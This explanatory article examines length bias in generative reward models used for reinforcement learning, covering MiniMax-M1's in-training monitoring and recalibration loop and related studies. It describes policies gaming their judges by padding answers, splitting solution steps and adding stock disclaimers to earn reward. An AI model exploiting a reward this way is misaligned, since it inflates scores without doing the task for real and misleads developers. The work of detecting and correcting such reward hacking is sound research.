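# Length bias in generative reward models during reinforcement learning: detection, recalibration and supporting fixes

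## Generative reward models and how reinforcement learning uses their scores

A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that judges another language model's answers by writing text, usually some reasoning followed by a score or a preference. Its scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model, called the policy, tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. If the GenRM gives long answers higher scores than their quality warrants, the policy can learn to write long answers because they score higher. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the company MiniMax, describes a procedure for addressing this problem that runs alongside training.

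For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a policy on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer with 1 if it was equivalent to the known solution and −1 if it was not. Computer code can similarly be run against tests. No such program exists for essays, because two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence. MiniMax therefore used rule-based rewards for mathematics, logic puzzles, programming problems and software repair, and a reward model for tasks such as creative writing and general question answering.

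A reward model scores answers so that people don't have to read and rate each one. Lambert (2025) calls this score a proxy objective in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training raises the score, which at best correlates with what users want.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and writes nothing. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's last internal state into a number. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The standard method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer, a relation known as the Bradley-Terry model:

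$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The score also comes without an explanation, so nobody can tell from it whether accuracy or length produced it.

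A GenRM uses a language model's ability to write. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, writes a short comparison, and then must give a verdict in a fixed format (A, B or tie). The prompt lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, but also instructs the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. These instructions partly conflict, since a longer answer has more room for depth and detail.

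*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a generative reward model as one that writes text from which software extracts a verdict. A capable general-purpose model can judge answers with only a prompt, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. Developers can also train a model to judge, for instance by teaching it to predict which of two answers people preferred.

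Generative reward models differ from scalar ones in that they write text before scoring, not in the form of the score. *RLBFF* (2025) illustrates this with one reward model of each type. Both receive a principle, answer Yes or No to whether the response satisfies it, and use the log-probability of Yes minus the log-probability of No as the reward. The scalar model uses only a single token of computation, while the generative model first reasons through the task and the principle. The survey also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number directly.

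### Three forms of judgement

A GenRM can grade an answer against a known correct one, which suits questions with a definite answer that can be worded in many ways. If the known answer is "half a litre" and the policy writes "500 ml", a program that compares strings will probably mark it wrong, while a competent judge will not. MiniMax used its GenRM this way for science and other factual questions, with a five-grade scale for agreement between the two answers. Because the grade depends on the known answer, the policy's writing style presumably affects it less.

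When no correct answer exists, developers can give the judge a reference answer for comparison. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord and the reference is four firm sentences. On MiniMax's scale, the policy's letter scores −1 if it is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better. A letter that makes the same complaint over two pages should score 0 at most, but a judge that favours length may give it 1. The choice of reference matters because it sets the standard for every answer to that prompt. MiniMax collected candidates from several models, checked their quality, and picked the most suitable ones with a scoring system modelled on Swiss-style tournaments.

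The judge can also compare the policy's answers with one another. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia had a GenRM read two answers to the same prompt, reason about the strengths and weaknesses of each, score both for helpfulness and rank them, and repeated this for every pair. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use only the preferences and count wins:

$$r(x,o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

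The term in the sum is 1 if answer $o_i$ beats answer $o_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. If summary A beats summaries B and C, and B beats C, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 (with $\alpha = 1$). A judge may also give inconsistent verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Each summary then has one win, so the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for each verdict several times, take the majority, and break cycles by overriding the preferences with the least support.

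They count wins because a GenRM naturally compares answers, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The probability that the judge assigns to its verdict could supply that number, but once the judge has written out its reasoning, the verdict often follows from the text almost with certainty, so the probability no longer distinguishes a narrow preference from a clear one.

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation because sixteen answers need 120 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also offer a version that compares each answer with a small set of anchors, which are answers from a fixed reference policy. With four anchors, sixteen answers need 64 comparisons. The anchors also give the reward a standard that stays fixed as the policy changes. When answers are compared only with each other, the average number of wins is always the same, however good or bad the answers are,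 so the average reward cannot show whether the policy is improving or whether all the answers have grown longer together.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training a model on scores. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as this estimate.

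A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt $q$ the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$. These are on-policy samples, meaning answers from the policy as it stands at that point in training. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt and *DAPO* 16. The reward model, or a rule, gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes the group-relative advantage, which sets how strongly training will reinforce the answer:

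$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four letters to the landlord receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy becomes more likely to produce letters like the first and less likely to produce letters like the last. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal.

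If the judge raises every score in a group by the same amount, the increase cancels out, so a preference for long answers affects training only when answers to the same prompt differ in length. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, small gaps between scores can produce advantages as large as those from wide gaps.

The last part of the step is the update. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to increase this objective, averaged over the answers in each group and then over prompts:

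$$J_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}$$

The sum runs over the $L_i$ tokens (words or pieces of words) in answer $o_i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. Raising the ratio increases the objective if the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so if the advantage is negative. The clip limits how much one batch can change a token's probability, but does not change the reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, once the probability of a token in an answer with a positive advantage has risen by a fifth, raising it further does not increase the objective.

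All the tokens in an answer share one advantage. If a letter wins because of its second sentence, the three paragraphs of padding after that sentence receive the same positive advantage. Training can separate the effect of the good sentence from that of the padding only by comparing the letter with other answers, over many prompts, and only if the judge does not reward the padding too.

### The KL penalty

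The final term of the objective is the KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

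The value is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

The KL penalty is an imprecise way to control length. GRPO averages it over the tokens of an answer, so an answer can double in length without a larger penalty as long as each added token is also likely under the reference model. Fluent padding easily meets this condition. Some PPO recipes instead sum the divergence over the whole answer and subtract it from the reward, so extra tokens do increase the penalty on average.

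Several recent recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* does so on the grounds that a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with software tools, also omits it, as does CISPO, the variant of GRPO that MiniMax used. According to Lambert, another reason for the trend is that the rewards in reasoning training have become harder to exploit. That is plausible for the first two recipes, which take their rewards from rules. It applies poorly to the tasks that MiniMax scored with a GenRM, where dropping the penalty removed one restraint on a policy that could exploit its judge.

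### Reasoning traces and final answers

Many policies now write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before the final answer. "Length" can refer to either part. The two lengths can change independently, so a policy may write ten pages of reasoning and a one-line answer. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) measures them separately.

A judge may receive only the final answer, as when Wang and colleagues withheld the reasoning trace from their reward models. Such a judge cannot reward a long trace directly, but the trace still receives the answer's advantage because the update covers every token the policy wrote. If longer thinking leads to answers that score better, whether or not the higher scores are justified, the trace will tend to grow as well. The length of the reasoning that the GenRM itself usually writes is a separate matter.

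### Length bias, length exploitation and reward hacking

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher when they are no better. If a longer proof fills a gap in a shorter one, it deserves a higher score, and giving it one is not length bias. The bias is a property of the reward model, so one can test for it on a fixed set of answers without training a policy.

Length exploitation occurs when a policy learns to write longer answers because the reward model gives them more reward. A biased reward model does not always lead to length exploitation, because the training run may be too short, or the answers to each prompt too similar in length, for the policy to learn this behavior. A policy can also start to write more because harder problems need more steps, which is not exploitation.

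Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Length exploitation is one example. Lambert mentions another, in which a policy repeats rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in how the reward model was made. He distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that has learned to exploit its judge can earn high scores on new prompts too, because the scores themselves are faulty. Exposing the exploitation therefore requires a held-out judge, meaning a person or model whose scores are never used as training reward.

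## The monitoring and recalibration procedure reported for MiniMax-M1

MiniMax released M1, an open-weight model, in June 2025. Most of its reinforcement learning tasks had answers that a rule could check: nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software tasks. Another 25,000 samples, roughly 15% of the total, came from general domains in which a GenRM supplied the reward. *MiniMax-M1* discusses length bias in this GenRM in only two paragraphs.

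### How MiniMax built and tested its judge

MiniMax does not report how many of the 25,000 samples have a known correct answer. For those that do, it tested the GenRM's five-grade scoring in two ways. It measured how often the GenRM agreed with human labels on a set of answers, including many that rule-based checkers had judged wrongly. It also had the GenRM pick the best of several answers to the same question. Suppose at least one of eight answers is correct for 80 out of 100 questions, and the GenRM picks a correct answer for 70. A perfect judge would have reached 80, so the 10-point gap is due to the GenRM's mistakes. MiniMax used both results to adjust the GenRM's training data and prompt. Neither test measures length bias directly, because a judge can reliably pick correct answers and still prefer the longest of them.

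On tasks without known answers, the GenRM compares the answer with a reference. If the prompt sets explicit constraints, the reward also includes a rule-based check that the answer meets them, and the GenRM scores only the answer's quality. A word limit, for example, would then restrain length even if the GenRM scored long answers higher.

To reduce bias in these comparisons, MiniMax collected blind preference judgements from several annotators to test the GenRM and filtered the GenRM's training data for consistency. One filter used position switching, in which the judge compares the same two answers in both orders and a verdict counts as consistent only if it stays the same. This addresses a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, but it does little about length, since a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick it in either order. Requiring several judges to agree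 has the same weakness if they all favour longer answers.

MiniMax trained the GenRM and then ran the Swiss-style tournament that chose the reference answers. Each round of such a tournament pairs competitors with similar records, so it can rank them without matching every possible pair. The timing suggests that the GenRM judged the matches, though MiniMax does not state this. If so, the GenRM's length bias may also have favoured long references, which the policy would then have had to beat from the start of training.

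### The bias and the offline remedies

MiniMax found that its GenRM favored longer outputs over concise ones that may have been better, regardless of reasoning quality. MiniMax gives no figure for how strong this preference was, such as how often the GenRM favored the longer of two equally good answers.

The company first tried to fix the GenRM offline, that is, before using it to train the policy. It made three changes:

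- **More varied training data.** MiniMax added answers with a wider range of lengths, sources and quality. If the data include poor long answers and good short ones, length becomes a less reliable shortcut for predicting which answer is better.
- **Adversarial examples.** These are examples designed to expose a model's weaknesses. MiniMax does not describe its own, but a padded answer paired with a better, shorter one would fit the purpose.
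- **A different architecture.** MiniMax writes only that it refined the design of the model.

According to MiniMax, offline evaluation and mitigation "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training". Offline tests did not reliably identify the GenRMs that would cause this bias, and fixes made before training often did not hold. This may be because an offline test uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and learns to write whatever scores well.

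The word "frequently" implies that MiniMax saw this more than once, but the report does not give a count, results for the individual remedies, or the amount of data behind them. The finding is therefore a reason not to rely on offline tests as the only safeguard, but it does not rule out that better data could have solved the problem.

### The loop

MiniMax's main response was to check for length exploitation while training was running. The procedure has four steps:

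1. **Monitor.** MiniMax computes metrics on the policy's outputs throughout training.
2. **Detect.** The metrics are meant to reveal whether the policy is writing disproportionately long outputs to raise its GenRM reward "without gains in task success or reasoning depth".
3. **Recalibrate.** If this happens, MiniMax adjusts the GenRM immediately.
4. **Continue.** Training resumes or carries on with the adjusted GenRM, and monitoring continues.

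The detection step uses both length and performance because longer outputs were often useful in this training run. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 68% to 80% during training as the average output grew to more than 20,000 tokens. An alarm based on length alone would have flagged this improvement as a fault.

On tasks that no rule can check, such as creative writing, the monitor needs a held-out judge or other evidence besides the GenRM's scores. Otherwise, a padded story that earns a higher score will look like an improvement. MiniMax does not say where its evidence came from or how it measured reasoning depth.

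Recalibration also affects only later rewards, so a policy that has already learned to pad its answers will keep doing so until training on the new rewards corrects it. Developers could instead return to a checkpoint from before the padding began, but MiniMax does not mention doing this.

Alongside the loop, MiniMax used reward shaping, value clipping and normalisation. In general, reward shaping adds to or transforms the reward, clipping confines a quantity to a fixed range, and normalisation rescales it. MiniMax says these were meant to make the reward less sensitive to extreme values caused by superficial features such as length, but it gives no formulas or settings. It is also unclear which extreme values it meant, since a comparison with a reference can only produce −1, 0 or 1. The term "value clipping" is ambiguous because it usually refers to clipping the output of a separate value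 model, which M1's training did not use.

### Missing details

MiniMax is much more specific about two other points in training where a measurement led to a change:

| Purpose | What MiniMax measured | Condition for acting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop repetitive text | Probability of each generated token | 3,000 consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 0.99 | End the output early |
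| Allow longer outputs | Perplexity (how improbable the generated text is under the model) and the 99th percentile of output length | Signs included stable perplexity and a 99th percentile close to the current limit | Raise the limit in steps from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens |
| Correct length bias | Unspecified metrics of length, task success and reasoning depth | No threshold given | Recalibrate the GenRM by an unspecified method |

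An engineer could implement the repetition rule from this description, but would have to invent most of the length-bias procedure. For example, "recalibration" could mean subtracting a correction from the scores, rewriting the judge's prompt or retraining the GenRM on recent outputs, and these methods differ greatly in effort and risk.

MiniMax also does not report how often it recalibrated. It may have done so dozens of times or hardly at all. If it rarely recalibrated, other parts of the training recipe kept length under control. An ablation (a comparison run with the loop switched off) would help settle this, but MiniMax published no such test of the loop or of the three supporting techniques. It did run controlled comparisons for CISPO, which matched *DAPO* on AIME 2024 in half the training steps.

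It is also unclear whether the GenRM's input included the policy's reasoning trace or only its final answer. MiniMax presents the bias as a problem in judging long chains of thought, which suggests that the input included the trace. However, some candidate references came from external models, and developers often hide their models' traces, so the comparisons may have covered only final answers. This affects which text the monitor should count when measuring length, since a GenRM can directly reward the length of a trace only if the trace is in its input.

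The report is therefore good evidence that a developer encountered length bias in a large training run, found its offline remedies inadequate and decided to monitor the policy during training, but it is not evidence that the loop worked. M1's final test results can't show whether it did, because they reflect the whole training recipe. On MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation judged by GPT-4o, the versions of M1 with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens both scored 44.7. MiniMax doesn't report the length of those answers or the score of a model trained without the loop. The missing details don't show that the loop failed, since a company may have commercial reasons to withhold a method that works.

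### Other choices that affected length

Several other parts of M1's training also influenced output length. CISPO has no KL penalty, and the length penalty that MiniMax adopted from *DAPO* applies only to outputs that approach or exceed the maximum length. That maximum was at least 40,000 tokens, so a letter could grow from one page to four without triggering the penalty.

CISPO also weights answers differently from GRPO. In GRPO, the tokens of each answer are averaged first, so a long answer and a short one count equally. CISPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

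$$J = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \mathrm{sg}(\hat{\rho}_{i,t})\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $\hat{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the clipped probability ratio from GRPO, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the algorithm treats it as a constant when computing the update. Every token now has the same weight, so an answer of 2,000 tokens has four times the total weight of a 500-token answer with the same advantage. If the GenRM favours long answers, training will tend to reinforce the answers with the most weight. The same weighting also penalises long answers more heavily when they lose.

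MiniMax had a related problem when it raised the output limit. Unsuccessful outputs lengthened faster than successful ones, and the training signal against them built up in their later parts until the policy began to end its outputs in garbled text. In response, MiniMax stopped repetitive outputs early, combined the token-level calculation with a per-answer one, and tightened the limits on each update.

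MiniMax began training with only rule-checked reasoning tasks, then gradually mixed in general ones. The aim was to preserve the policy's skill in mathematics and code while broadening its abilities, not to control length. But by the time the GenRM's scores entered training, the policy had probably learned to reason at length, and long reasoning continued to earn reward on mathematics problems. This habit may have partly carried over to essays and letters. If so, longer outputs on general tasks would not prove that the policy was exploiting the GenRM, and recalibrating the GenRM would not fully correct them.

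### Later MiniMax publications

Three later MiniMax publications do not fill these gaps. In a summary of a July 2025 technical seminar on M1, MiniMax (2025) reports that Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at Anthropic, called reward modelling for tasks without known answers an ongoing challenge. The summary contains nothing further about monitoring or recalibration.

By 2026 the company had turned to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. According to MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), a post about the system that trained its M2.5 model, the reward for these tasks includes a bonus for finishing quickly. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the formula:

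$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}, \qquad r_t^{\text{speed}} = h\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{completion}}}{T_{\text{baseline}}}\right)$$

The process term covers intermediate behaviour, such as errors in calling tools, and the performance term covers the task itself. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the first two terms. The function $h$ falls as completion time rises relative to a baseline. Writing more text takes time, so this reward somewhat discourages long outputs without relying on a judge's preferences. The effect is indirect, because an agent can also save time by running several tools at once and then use some of that time to write extra text.

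MiniMax's newer recipe also mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in each stage of training, instead of introducing general tasks only after reasoning tasks. MiniMax made the change because training on one domain after another had eroded earlier skills. Training on general tasks from the beginning gives developers an earlier baseline for the policy's answer lengths on them.

The closest parallel to M1's loop appears in the M2 models' training for role-play. MiniMax derived the reward from users' feedback, used statistical methods to remove biases from it, and monitored entropy to limit reward hacking. Entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are, and a sharp fall can mean the policy has settled on a narrow trick that scores well. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* does not list length among the biases and, like the M1 report, gives no threshold.

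MiniMax has also automated some of the monitoring of its training runs. Its M2.7 model reads logs, diagnoses unusual metrics and adjusts configurations. It handles 30% to 50% of the reinforcement learning team's daily workload, while people review major decisions. The company does not say whether the metrics M2.7 checks include the length of the policy's outputs.

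## Why generative reward models favour long answers and how training amplifies it

MiniMax reported that its GenRM favoured long answers but did not explain why. Research on other judges points to several causes, most of which could affect scalar reward models too. The resulting preference may be slight, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a large change in the policy's outputs.

### Sources of the bias

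A reward model can learn a preference for length from the labels in its training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Replacing the raters with a language model does not solve this, because the labels then reflect that model's biases.

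Some developers use human and model-generated labels in sequence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large GenRM on Reddit users' votes for short stories, had it relabel pairs of stories, and trained smaller GenRMs on the new labels. A preference for length in the votes could pass through both steps, although the dataset's creators had filtered the pairs by length.

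Longer answers also tend to meet more of a judge's criteria. Suppose a judge checks an answer about migraines for ten facts, and a short answer includes four. Five more paragraphs on the subject will probably include a few of the other six, and the judge deducts nothing for paragraphs that include none.

Lenient judging increases this advantage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. It compared each grader's decisions with the majority vote of three stronger models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of its decisions and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%. During training, graders often accepted a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or gave credit for text that was merely on the right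 topic. Longer answers therefore have more chances to earn credit by mistake from such a grader.

Rubrics can favour length because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that those rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those rewarding the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

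Judges may also miss more errors in long answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained GenRMs to judge mathematical solutions step by step and used them to reward a policy. In some runs, the policy started splitting simple operations into many small steps. The GenRM evaluated these long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as incorrect.

The formula that converts judgements into a reward also matters. One of Rahman and colleagues' formulas based 40% of the reward on the fraction of steps judged correct. A solution with one wrong step out of five scores 0.8 on that part. Splitting its four correct steps into nineteen raises the score to 0.95 without fixing the error. Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. These results concern steps rather than tokens,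 so they do not measure length directly, but they show that the same kind of judge can push a policy towards more steps or fewer, depending on the formula.

### When length is a merit, and how preferences vary by task

A longer answer is better when the added text gives readers something they need. An answer about a drug should mention its dangerous interactions, even if this doubles the length. Developers therefore cannot simply aim for a judge whose scores are uncorrelated with length.

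How strongly judges favour length seems to depend on the task, although the most direct evidence is old. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets of paired answers. The preferred answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs for general questions, 59.6% for technical questions and 63.1% for conversations. The labels came from human raters, users' upvotes and an automatic procedure respectively, so the task may not be the only reason for the differences.

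In the same study, Singhal and colleagues ran a small test of language models as judges. A policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judges compared the longest with an ordinary answer from the same policy. The longest answer won 57% of comparisons on technical questions, 48% on general questions and 52% in conversations. Only the result for technical questions differed significantly from 50%, even though picking the longest answer increased average length least on that task, by 23%. The judges may have been biased towards long technical answers, or those answers may have been better.

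### How training amplifies a small preference

Consider a policy $\pi$ that answers a single prompt and receives reward $R(y)$ for answer $y$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

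where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take the logarithm of this equation, solve for $R(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

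The optimal policy thus multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 7.4 times what it was under the reference policy.

Now suppose that all the answers are equally good, but the judge adds $a$ to the reward for every token. Suppose also that the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Under the optimal policy, the probability density of length $L$ is proportional to

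$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{aL}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a higher mean:

$$\mu^* = \mu + \frac{a s^2}{\beta}$$

With $a = 0.001$, $s = 200$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the average length rises by 0.001 × 40,000 / 0.05 = 800 tokens. If the reference policy averaged 500 tokens, the optimal policy would average 1,300.

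The preference behind this change is small. An answer that is 200 tokens longer than another gets 0.2 more reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge with this preference would choose the longer answer about 55% of the time.

According to the formula, halving $\beta$ doubles the growth in length. Doubling the spread of the reference lengths quadruples the growth, because the reference policy already gives very long answers some probability, which the exponential factor then multiplies.

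The example is idealised. It describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and a real run may stop well before that. A reward with an upper limit cannot keep rising by the same amount per token, so growth should slow as answers approach the top score. The example's penalty also applies to the whole answer, whereas GRPO averages the penalty over tokens and so restrains length less.

Without a KL penalty, $\beta$ is zero, and if the reward keeps rising with length, there is no optimal length. Growth then stops only when something else limits it, such as the maximum output length, a length penalty, a levelling-off in the judge's scores or the end of the run. The starting policy still affects how fast the answers grow, since training can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. MiniMax trained M1 under these conditions.

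### Earlier results with scalar reward models

Studies from 2023 had already found this pattern in scalar reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 answers scored by a standard reward model.

Singhal and colleagues found that PPO training raised average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in conversations. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvements within these length groups accounted for only 2% of the gain on general questions, 27% in conversations and 53% on technical questions. The technical answers had started close to the maximum length, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

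In these experiments, length bias began to grow before reinforcement learning. On general questions, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

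Singhal and colleagues also tripled the strength of the KL penalty. Under the idealised formula, this should cut the growth in length to a third. Growth fell further on general questions, from 130 tokens to 20, but hardly changed in conversations, going from 35 tokens to 38. The formula therefore helps explain the mechanism but does not reliably predict how long a particular policy's answers will be.

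### Training runs with generative judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions. For each criterion in a rubric, a generative judge wrote a short explanation and decided whether the answer met the criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. For each subject, the researchers ran GRPO twice with the same settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

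Answers grew longer in all four runs. With the weak judge, they became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times with the strong judge. Only the judge differed between the two runs in each subject, which suggests that weak judging caused some of the growth. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, so chance differences between runs may have contributed to the gap.

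In the medical run with the strong judge, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers then examined which criteria the policy had learned to meet, and whether longer answers met more of them. The correlations below compare answers to the same prompt at eight points in training.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Change in satisfaction (percentage points) | Correlation with length |
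|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | +12.5 | 0.374 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | +18.1 | 0.323 |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | +5.7 | 0.113 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | +34.9 | 0.421 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | +23.4 | 0.296 |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **+14.9** | **0.525** |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | −6.3 | −0.087 |
| Contains no factual errors | 3.6% | +2.9 | 0.068 |
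| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **−2.0** | **−0.005** |

Satisfaction rose most for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer as a standard sentence. The absence criteria had no overall relationship with length.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only correlational. Answers grew longer and met more of the presence criteria during training, but this does not show that one change caused the other. Testing this directly would require changing the balance of criteria and retraining the policy, which the researchers leave for future work.

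The longer answers were more complete but worse in other respects. Three frontier models, without seeing the rubric, used seven-point scales to rate answers from before and after training. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. They preferred the original policy on 78.4% of prompts, but preferred the trained policy on 85.8% when they judged with the rubric. The instructions for judging without the rubric emphasised factual accuracy and treated padding as a flaw, which may have widened this gap.

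In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several reward systems on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. They trained two policies with about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Llama 3.1 family and one from Qwen3. In one system, GPT-5 gave every answer a numerical score. In their own system, also called RLAR, an AI agent chose or created a scoring tool for each query, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

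Feng and colleagues report that policies trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote outputs about 30% longer than those trained with reward systems based partly on rules. Their average lengths imply that the outputs were 43% longer than with RLAR for the Llama policy and 48% longer for the Qwen3 policy. The outputs were also 33% and 37% longer, respectively, than those of the same models before training.

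Some of this growth may have been useful. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Qwen3 policy's accuracy rose from 32% to 92% with the GPT-5 judge. RLAR reached 94% with shorter outputs on average, so the extra length was probably unnecessary for this gain. The chat scores are weaker evidence because GPT-5 both provided the training reward and did the final evaluation. Feng and colleagues attribute the longer outputs to the judge's bias towards verbosity, but the reward systems differed in many ways and they did not isolate the effect of length.

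Training with a GenRM does not always make outputs longer. With Skywork-Critic, another generative judge in the study, the Llama policy's outputs became 30% shorter than before training, and the Qwen3 policy's became 35% shorter.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a policy to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge compared each predicted line with what the person had said, giving one score for similarity of meaning and another for including all the relevant information. The policy and the judge both started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The second score gives the policy no reason to leave anything out.

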